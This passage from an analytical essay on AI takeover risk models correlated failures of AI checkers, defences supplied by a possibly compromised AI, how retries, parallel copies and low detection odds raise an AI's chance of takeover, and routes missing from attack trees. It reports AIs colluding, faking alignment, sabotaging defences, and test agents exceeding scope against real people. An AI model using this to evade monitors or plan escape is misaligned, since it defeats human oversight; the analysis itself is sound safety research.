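| Second probe: both accept a false claim | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation but barely changed the joint errors, partly because the pairs from different families included some of the less accurate models. Under the two-layer formula, a modest drop in correlation also reduces joint errors only modestly. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.36, so that 9.8% of attacks get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while improving each checker until it misses 15% reduces it to 6.8% at the original correlation. In the study, joint errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair, so the choice of particular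 models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

A second defence may add more if it works differently from the first. Yang tested AI checkers and a set of fixed rules on 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two AI checkers that each missed 10.5% of the actions missed 5.2% together, but would have missed only 1.1% if their errors had been independent. The fixed rules were slightly worse alone, missing 13.4%, but the rules and an AI checker together missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected if their errors were independent. Nobody was adapting the actions to get past these defences. On one set of unfamiliar actions, the rules alone missed more than half, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them all.

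### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also rely on several layers to give an AI safe goals. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten independent techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail only once in ten billion cases. If the ten always failed together, the chance of them all failing would still be 10%.

They examined seven techniques and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail:

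- Developers won't accept the cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- AIs learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AIs collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task makes an AI misbehave in many other areas.
- Checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- What an AI learned in safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Conditions that could defeat it |
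|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 5 |
| Training on AI feedback | 6 |
| A weaker supervisor training a stronger AI | 6 |
| Debate between AIs, with a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Changing how an AI represents ideas internally | 2 |
| "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| People splitting hard tasks among weaker AIs to train a stronger one | 2 |

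The first three techniques require the fewest resources, but using them together may add little protection because the same five conditions could make all of them fail. Debate and changes to internal representations complement each other much better because only the last condition could make both fail. Whether debate works in practice is still an open question.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the entries are debatable. For task-splitting, they rule out deception and collusion in their table but treat both as possible problems in their text. They also give no probabilities. Two techniques that deception could defeat might not both fail against the same deceptive AI, so we can't get a value for β or ρ from the counts.

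### Who supplies the defences

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has an ending in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could surely fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

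Buterin thinks defences could block the last steps of the takeover. Against an engineered pandemic, cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four, quick warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. Software developers could use AI to find flaws before releasing their programs, and people could use AIs loyal to them to resist manipulation. Even imperfect defences might deter the AI from attacking if they created a good chance that the attack would partly fail.

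The 18-fold figure assumes that no single cause disables all three measures. Buterin recognises this kind of problem and sets three conditions for success:

- The AI doesn't control all the local authorities responsible for physical security.
- It can't hack every region's defences at once.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to build defences.

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and much of the discussion there was about a different common cause of failure. The commenter Abram Demski pointed out that in the scenario, AIs would supply all these defences, and the best AIs would be working together. They could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plan, or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo similarly expected the leading companies to absorb or defeat their rivals, leaving no comparable AI that people could trust.

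When one AI supplies every layer of defence, the risk that it is compromised can account for most of the risk that all the layers fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is secretly helping the attacker, in which case every layer fails. Otherwise, each of three layers independently misses 10% of attempts. The chance that all three fail is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.001), or about 20.1%. Adding more layers from the same supplier cannot bring it below 20%.

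Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought people might notice the sabotage, because human experts could list the 50 most promising defences themselves and would be suspicious if the AI's list left one out. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about which projects mattered, so they wouldn't see an omission as evidence of bad intent. Lukas Finnveden thought pressure from the whole company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted that this would be a different situation, but expected the company's leaders to trust their AI.

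They also disagreed about how much a second supplier would help. Kokotajlo feared that safe AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose. Davidson thought six months would matter little if a takeover required years of building, so even one company with a safe AI would be valuable. Finnveden warned that if every company's AI were misaligned, the AIs might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might prefer a deal with people and expose the others. Finnveden supported offering such deals but doubted they would work reliably.

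Buterin agrees with Kokotajlo that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead of all the others. They mainly disagree about whether that will happen. The research on shared errors also weakens Buterin's case, because even honest AIs from rival companies may overlook the same attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software. If similar models write, defend and test a program, the models defending and testing it may be unable to see a flaw that the first model introduced. Buterin's physical defences, such as air filters, look stronger because they don't share an AI's blind spots, provided that people can check that they work.

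### What independence costs

A defender may have to accept a worse layer to get a more independent one. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of attacks. If the second also misses 10%, and the two layers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5% of attacks get past both. If the second misses 30% but is independent of the first, only 3% get past both.

Yang's tests gave similar results. Across four panels of three AI checkers, adding the fixed rules caught 86 more bad actions in total, while adding a fourth AI checker caught 22 more. These figures count referrals to a human as misses. If referrals count as catches, the gains are 31 and 21, so the value of the rules depends partly on whether a competent person is available to review the doubtful cases.

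Safety techniques with fewer shared weaknesses tend to have major drawbacks. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and splitting up every task takes a great deal of human work. Companies racing one another are unlikely to accept either drawback, though publicly funded projects might. So although competition makes a second supplier possible, it can also make that supplier less safe. Kokotajlo thought that making an AI safe would probably set a company back by more than three months, which might be too long for it to stay close to the leaders.

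Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. But Ron and colleagues' results suggest that these cheaper versions are also less independent, since versions written by similar models can contain the same mistake.

Defenders also have to spend resources measuring models' independence, because they can't judge it by who made each model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes company and design labels as weak guides to independence and recommends comparing how the models behave. That usually means tests with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues offer a method that partly avoids this need by giving two models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept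 both statements, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. The method can't find a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Testing becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. To be 95% confident that a set of layers misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss, and for one in a million, about three million. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, concludes that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at extremely low failure rates. The paper is about software that has to handle ordinary operating conditions, whereas a test of defences against takeover would also need attacks as good as those of an AI that may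 not exist yet.

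## Retries and re-planning

The example tree's 6.1% allows the AI one try at each step. An AI that fails without anyone noticing could simply try again, and a required stage then works like an OR-node with one branch for each attempt. If every try has an independent 0.1 chance of success, the chance of passing the stage within 20 tries is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If each try at a stage independently has a 10% chance of success, an AI that needs three stages succeeds 0.1% of the time with one try at each, but 68% of the time with up to 20 tries at each. Required stages therefore protect people much less if the AI can try again after failing.

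### What a failed try costs

Failure usually carries some risk for the attacker. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, and d the chance that a failed try ends the whole campaign, for instance because people find the AI and delete every copy. If the try fails but the campaign survives, the AI is back where it started. Call its chance of eventual success q. The AI can succeed immediately, or it can fail, survive the failure and face the same chance q again:

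q = p + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × q.

Moving the q terms to one side gives q × (p + (1 − p)d) = p, so

q = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.1 and each failure ends the campaign with probability d = 0.5, then each try has a 45% chance of ending the campaign in failure. The AI therefore succeeds before that happens in 10 cases out of 55, or about 18%. When p is small, the AI's chances are roughly even if d is about equal to p.

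| Chance that a failed try ends the campaign | One stage, p = 0.1 | Three stages, p = 0.1 each | Example tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single tries) | 10% | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.6% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 4.6% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 33% | 79% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 77% | 95% |

In the last column, a "try" means one pass through all the routes to a stage. The tree's numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that p and d never change, so 79% is not a forecast. An expert who gives the infrastructure stage a probability of 0.28 has to say whether that covers one try or all the tries the AI can make. If the estimate already allows for retries, applying the formula would count them twice.

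The value of d depends on the defenders as well as the AI. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had one team run the same simulated attack on two organisations that operate critical services. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The attackers still reached the most sensitive systems in both, so defenders can notice an attack without ending it. If people notice half of an AI's failed tries, and a tenth of their responses end the campaign, d is only 0.05.

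### When the first failure settles the matter

Retries help only if the outcome can differ from one try to the next. Suppose 10% of the AIs that might attempt a stage can always pass it, and the other 90% never can. If we don't know which kind of AI is making the attempt, we should give the first try a 0.1 probability of success. We should give 20 tries the same probability, because an AI that fails once will fail every time.

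If an AI's average chance of success is 10% per try, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries can be anywhere from 10% to 88%. It is 10% if all the uncertainty is about whether the AI is able to succeed, and 88% if the outcome of each try is independent luck.

Retrying seems to help with some real tasks but not others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each mixed task half the time, its chance of solving a randomly chosen task would be 50% with one run and 66% with six. Six independent tries at 50% each would give a 98% chance of at least one success. More runs could not raise GPT-5's chance above about 67%, because it always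 failed on a third of the tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites METR data on repeated runs of the same model on the same task. In 83% of the sets of runs, every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A failure on these tasks is therefore fairly good evidence that the model will fail again.

### What survives a failure

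An AI that fails at a step can retry it, switch to another route or restart the whole plan. Retrying keeps everything the AI has already achieved. Switching routes keeps the completed stages but wastes any preparation that was useful only for the old route. Restarting loses the completed stages too.

Keeping progress after a failure makes a large difference even if failures never end the campaign. With three stages that each have a 0.1 chance of success per try, an AI that keeps its progress needs 30 tries on average. If it must start over after every failure, it needs about 1,110. If each failure also has a 5% chance of ending the campaign, the AI that keeps its progress succeeds 33% of the time, and the one that starts over succeeds 2% of the time. In the example tree, the figures are 79% and 57%.

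How much an AI keeps after a failed attempt depends on the stage. An AI that fails to obtain extra servers still has the ones it was using, but one that fails to evade shutdown may lose its hardware and its running copies, and would have to start again from any copy that people missed. A defender who can't prevent every retry can still try to make the AI lose more each time it fails.

Switching routes is most useful when retrying can't work, for example because the current route depends on a weakness that doesn't exist. The AI has to recognise this before it can respond by switching. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that introduced time horizons, compared transcripts from an early GPT-4 agent with those from a newer agent. The older agent tended to repeat actions that had failed, while the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes. Agents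 still struggled in settings without clear feedback.

Lack of feedback may be a bigger obstacle for takeover than for programming. An AI can test a program to see whether it works, but an AI trying to win over a government might not learn for months whether its approach was working. An AI that can't recognise a bad plan won't know when to replace it, and recent models still have trouble judging work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

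If the AI learns from its failures, the formula understates its chances. Suppose its chance of success starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points after each failure. It then has an 85% chance of succeeding within five tries, compared with 41% if its chance stays at 10% on each try. But defenders can also learn, and if they halve the AI's chance after each failure, starting from 10%, its chance of ever succeeding is only about 19%, even with unlimited tries.

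Copies of an AI can also try at the same time. If 20 copies finish before anyone reacts, at least one passes a stage with p = 0.1 in 88% of cases, whatever the value of d. But if exposing one failed copy lets people stop all the others and undo any success, parallel tries can be worse than sequential ones. With d = 0.05, the 20 copies then succeed only 35% of the time, compared with 69% for an AI that tries repeatedly and stops as soon as one try works. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so 20 copies may amount to far fewer than 20 independent tries.

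### How agents do on long tasks

Most of the evidence on long chains of steps comes from software. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data fitted a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. A long AND-node without retries would produce this pattern, and Ord took it as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

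Human success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also suggested that the pattern could come from combining data on people of different abilities.

Ord has since changed his mind about the agents, and wrote in 2026 that they "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Their chance of failing per minute seems to fall as a task goes on. Zhao argues that time-horizon data can't show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found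 that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI.

In Zhao's own experiments, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to carry out a chain of simple calculations in which every step could be checked. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 of 800 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the difference came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt. A larger model might do better, but the result suggests that a success rate measured on a step by itself may not hold in a long plan.

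Horizons have grown greatly since Ord's analysis, when the best agent's was 59 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The exact values are uncertain. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November.

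Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of completing a week's work, and a project takes ten weeks. On Ord's original model, it finishes the project about 0.1% of the time. But if it can check each week's work and redo it whenever it fails, it will eventually finish, after about 20 weeks of work on average. A short time horizon is therefore weak protection against a long plan if the AI can divide the plan into parts and check each one.

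### Tests in which failure is free

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests longer sequences with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that an agent tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model finished 3 of 10 attempts in the first round of testing and averaged 22 steps. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version of the model and for a second range, Cooling Tower.

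The AI Security Institute's hardest range is Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Range | Runs solved | At least one success in 3 runs | In 5 runs |
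|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 66% | 83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 94% | 99% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 66% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 66% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 100% | 100% |

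The last two columns are rough because they treat each observed rate as the true one and the runs as independent. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 78%. Still, the two ranges illustrate both kinds of stage. Luck mattered on The Last Ones, so a few extra runs would make an unreliable attacker fairly reliable. On Zero Energy, extra runs would not have helped the older model much, and the newer models didn't need them.

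Money would hardly limit the number of tries, since Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. For a real attacker, the main risk of failing would be exposure, which these tests leave out. The first two ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had no security team watching either, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

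An agent in such a test can fail at a step as often as its computing budget allows, so d is zero. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent has a 50% chance of success on each try. If d is zero and the budget is unlimited, the agent always finishes. If each failed try has a 1% chance of ending the attack, it finishes 73% of the time, and if that chance is 5%, it finishes 21% of the time. An agent could therefore score perfectly on an unwatched network and still fail often on a watched one, although the success rate would drop much less for a model skilled enough to make few mistakes.

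### Who gets only one try

Yudkowsky and other pessimists argue that humanity gets only one try at making a powerful AI safe. If an AI takes lasting control, people can't learn from the mistake and try again. They can practise on weaker systems, but a method that works on an AI too weak to take over may fail on one strong enough to do so.

Others reply that the AI also gets only one try. A failed attempt shows people that the AI is dangerous, and they will shut it down, study it and guard against others like it. Goertzel's expectation that an AI with bad values would give itself away early supports this view.

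The two arguments are compatible because one is about what happens after the AI succeeds and the other is about what happens after it fails. Success is final by definition, since the root of the tree is control that humans cannot reverse. A failed attempt is final only if d is close to 1, which requires people to notice the failure, recognise it as part of a takeover attempt, and remove every copy of the AI.

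An incident at the AI Security Institute gives some idea of how people respond. On 28 July 2026, its staff noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. The trade publication Mobile Europe reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, agents had gone beyond what the institute intended, and some had acted against real people and organisations. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the institute ended the tests, quarantined the systems involved, and later that day disabled access to the models it had been testing.

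Exposure stopped every copy in the test, including those in the other 112 runs, but it did not stop people from using such agents. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring. By October it was ready to resume most of its testing. The agents were not attempting a takeover, and people would probably react far more strongly to an open attempt. But an early step towards one might look no worse than this incident.

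The value of d therefore probably differs between stages. An AI could make many quiet attempts to get more hardware, but might have only one chance to survive once people were determined to switch it off. If d is 0.05 for compute in the example tree and 1 for the other two stages, the chance of takeover is 12%, about twice the original figure but far below the 79% for an AI that can retry easily at every stage.

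Even if each AI gets only one try, people may face many AIs. Suppose ten misaligned AIs attempt a takeover one after another, each with a 6.1% chance of success. If people learn nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one AI succeeds is 47%. If they learn enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chance, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 12%.

The pessimists' strongest reply is that lessons from failed attempts may not carry over to more capable systems. An AI that expects only one try has a reason to wait until its chances are good, so the failures people see may come mostly from weak or careless systems. Defences that stopped those systems might do little against a more capable one that had studied how the earlier ones were caught.

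But waiting can be risky for an AI, because its developer may replace it with a newer model that has different goals, or another AI may act first. Sotala's desperate AIs attack early for reasons like these. Such an AI would have to choose between a poor chance of success now and perhaps no chance later. If it tried and failed, the attempt would warn people while that AI was not yet strong enough to win.

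## Routes the tree leaves out

People can learn from a failed attempt about the route it used, but not about routes that nobody has tried. Most calculations so far have assumed that the example tree's seven steps are the only ones. Analysts can include only what they have thought of, so a takeover tree probably omits at least one way of reaching a goal, called an unmodelled branch. How much the omission matters depends on where the branch would attach to the tree.

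### The same gap in different places

Suppose the analyst overlooked one route to each stage, and each of these routes has a 0.2 chance of working. (This number is invented, like the others.) The probability of acquiring compute rises from 0.496 to 0.597, of evading shutdown from 0.44 to 0.552, and of controlling infrastructure from 0.28 to 0.424. The chance of takeover then rises from 6.1% to 14.0%.

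Now suppose the analyst listed every route to the three stages but missed a bypass, a way to take lasting control without going through them. If the bypass also has a probability of 0.2, the chance of takeover is

1 − (1 − 0.061) × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.249.

| What the tree leaves out | Chance of takeover | After the defender closes all seven listed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.1% | 0 |
| A 0.2 route to compute | 7.4% | 0 |
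| A 0.2 route to shutdown evasion | 7.7% | 0 |
| A 0.2 route to infrastructure | 9.3% | 0 |
| A 0.2 route to each stage | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| A 0.2 bypass straight to the root | 24.9% | 20% |

A defender who closes all seven listed steps may still be at risk. If only one stage has a hidden route, the AI still fails at the other two. If every stage has one, and each works with probability 0.2, the AI gets through all three 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Closing the listed steps also does not block the bypass.

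A defender who relied on a single stage would be worse off. Closing both infrastructure steps stops all twelve plans in the tree, but if each stage has a hidden route, the AI would still succeed 6.6% of the time (0.597 × 0.552 × 0.2). That is slightly more than the 6.1% the analyst calculated before the defender did anything.

A bypass would double the tree's 6.1% probability of success if it had a 6.5% chance of working. A missing infrastructure route would need a 39% chance, a missing shutdown route 79%, and a missing compute route 98%. An analyst with limited time should therefore look for ways to skip stages before looking for more ways to acquire servers. The same difference affects how a defender should spend money.

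The 0.8% figure assumes that the hidden routes are independent. But one ability that nobody expected, such as great skill at persuasion, might open a route at every stage. If the three hidden routes always work or fail together, the AI succeeds 24.9% of the time before the defender closes every listed route and 20% of the time afterward, the same as with the bypass.

### How people judge what they can't see

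An analyst might add a branch labelled "other" and ask experts how likely it is. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), tested how well people make such estimates. They drew a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree and estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged under each branch. Another group saw the tree with three branches removed.

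The mechanics should have moved all of the breakdowns from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they moved only about half. If the missing branches accounted for 40 breakdowns out of 100, for example, the mechanics would add about 20 to "all other problems" and put the other 20 under the branches they could still see. People who weren't mechanics did worse.

Comparing the two groups' estimates provides good evidence that people's estimates depend on what the tree they are given shows, but it doesn't establish which group was closer to the truth about cars. These mechanics also knew the missing faults from their own work, whereas no expert has ever seen an AI take over.

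Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may fail to think of causes that aren't in front of them. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under one of the remaining headings. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Organisers of a takeover study could address these respectively by asking experts to list routes before showing them the tree, writing clearer labels, and warning them that the tree is incomplete.

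Engineers had a similar argument about nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system, according to Jackson and colleagues. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what the safety systems and operators do next. Critics doubted that the study had found all the important ways a reactor could fail. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the commission that nobody could draw a complete set of trees, even in principle, and that the study had greatly understated its margin of error.

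The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities for reactor accidents were too high or too low, but it thought the method was worth using more widely. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that the nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' 2026 workshop reached a similar view about AI. There are no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is large enough, and coverage is partial even in cybersecurity. This is one reason participants suggested treating many results as lower bounds, which are a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

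The example tree's 6.1% chance of takeover may not even be a lower bound, because the listed steps may be overestimated. If every step is really half as likely as stated, adding a hidden route with probability 0.2 to each stage raises the chance of takeover only from 0.9% to 5.1%, which is still below 6.1%.

### An attacker who can think of more

Unlike a worn car part, an intelligent attacker might well look for routes that the tree leaves out. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do.

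Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice playing against a strong chess program can't imagine every move it might make, but can be sure it won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw with a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can work out the whole game. Yudkowsky warns, however, that every game and every computer is part of the real world. An AI confined to noughts and crosses might use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to attack its opponent.

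Yudkowsky uses the term "strong uncontainability" for cases where the agent knows facts that people don't, and people wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if they saw it. For example, someone in the eleventh century might understand cooling a house by running river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't see why an air conditioner should work if they were shown a sketch of one.

An incomplete tree is a bigger problem when the attacker is superhuman. Such an attacker probably has more routes that nobody has listed, and it has a reason to prefer them because defenders will have concentrated on the routes they know about. An expert who estimates the "other" branch for this attacker has to guess the combined chance of success of methods they can't imagine.

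Yudkowsky points out that even an AI less capable than people could surprise them by searching among possibilities that people find hard to explore. But his argument is about the limits of human prediction, so it can't establish that a successful hidden route exists. A chess program that a novice can't predict at all still can't win with only its king left.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

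On 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses, not publicly reported before, in several cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The companies traced them to the mathematics behind those methods and said they had been there all along.

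An attack tree can therefore omit a route that existed long before anyone drew the tree. Someone who treated the affected encryption as secure in 2025, for example, would have made this mistake. Cryptography also protects logins, private messages and software updates, among other things, so one mathematical weakness could in principle make several steps of an attack possible at once.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

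But the case is limited evidence about takeover. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Nobody has publicly named the algorithms or explained the methods, so outsiders can't judge how much an attacker could do with them.

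Breaking some encryption would also be far from enough to take over the world. An AI that could read protected messages or impersonate a trusted computer might have a new way to get compute, but it would still need hardware and electricity. In the example tree, the weaknesses look more like extra routes within the stages than a way to skip the stages and reach the root.

It is also debatable whether an analyst would have missed this branch. Cryptographers have always known that someone might break an algorithm, and a careful analyst could have included "the encryption fails" as a step with a small probability. If so, the December findings would mainly correct that probability rather than add a branch. The findings also weren't strongly uncontainable in Yudkowsky's sense, since people could confirm that the weaknesses were real once they had seen them.

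The findings do show that a tree may also be incomplete because people who know about a branch may have to keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their results and consulted the US government about what to disclose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Analysts outside the companies and governments involved could add a branch for the weaknesses but would have little basis for estimating its probability.

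### Needs that hold whatever the route

Sceptics of takeover can reply that an AI may reach a stage by a route people can't imagine and still need that stage. Nobody in the eleventh century could have designed an air conditioner, but the machine still needs a source of energy. An AI likewise needs hardware and power, however it gets them. If physical needs define the stages, every missing branch must attach below one of them, where it changes the estimate less than a bypass would. Even if an overlooked infrastructure route were certain to work, the chance of takeover in the example tree would be 22%, lower than with a bypass that had a 0.2 chance of working.

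The example tree meets this standard only in part. An AI physically needs compute, although better software might reduce how much hardware it requires. The need to survive shutdown follows from the meaning of "lasting control". But the infrastructure stage requires physical systems that work without human help, and no law of nature prevents an AI from keeping control forever while forcing people to repair its power stations.

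With the stage worded this way, permanent forced labour would be a way around it. If the analyst renamed the stage "keep the hardware powered and repaired", forced labour would be another route to it. Under either wording, forced labour with a probability of 0.2 would raise the chance of takeover to 9.3%. But with the narrower name, the analyst is more likely to assume that closing the two listed steps would be enough, and less likely to ask who else might do the repairs. If the defender closed both steps, an AI that used forced labour would still succeed 4.4% of the time.

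Cotra's suggestion of tiny self-copying machines as an alternative to robots tests how well a stage is named. If an analyst had named the stage "build a robot workforce", they would have to redraw the tree to include these machines. If they had named it after the need the robots meet, they could add the machines as another route.

Physical needs limit where unknown routes can attach, but they don't limit how likely those routes are to work, so a real need may still be easy to meet. If the hidden route at each stage had a 0.9 chance of working instead of 0.2, an AI would succeed 73% of the time after a defender had closed every listed step. The sceptics' reply is strongest when a need takes a lot of material and time to meet. A new way to make chips would probably still require factories, which people might notice, whereas a new way to break into existing servers might leave little to see.

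### Looking for missing branches

The easiest remedy is to add a catch-all branch like those in Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH. This reminds readers that the list is incomplete, but the experiment with mechanics suggests that people will assign the branch too low a probability. If an expert puts the chance of an unlisted bypass at 5% but, like the mechanics, has allowed for only half of what is missing, the estimate should be 10%, which raises the example tree's result from 10.8% to 15.5%. That correction is very crude, so it is probably better to try a range of values and report how sensitive the result is to them.

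Another approach is to estimate what is missing from the rate at which people find new things. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a formula for this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If a list contains n observations, and f₁ of the kinds on it have appeared exactly once, then

P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose testers record 200 successful attacks on a system, and 12 of the routes appear only once. The formula gives a chance of about 12/200, or 6%, that the next successful attack will use a route not yet on the list. If every route had appeared many times, the list would be close to complete for attackers of that kind.

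Analysts can estimate how many routes a tree leaves out with a method ecologists use to count fish. Ecologists mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team of analysts finds 20 takeover routes and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so it probably found about half of all the routes, which implies a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five are missing.

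That estimate depends on the teams working independently. If they think alike, they may have 14 routes in common. They would then have found 21 in all, and the estimated total would also be about 21, so the list would look complete even if both teams had missed the same routes. The workshop's experts favoured using several models with different assumptions, which can expose gaps where the models differ. But agreement between the models is reassuring only if their builders would have noticed different things.

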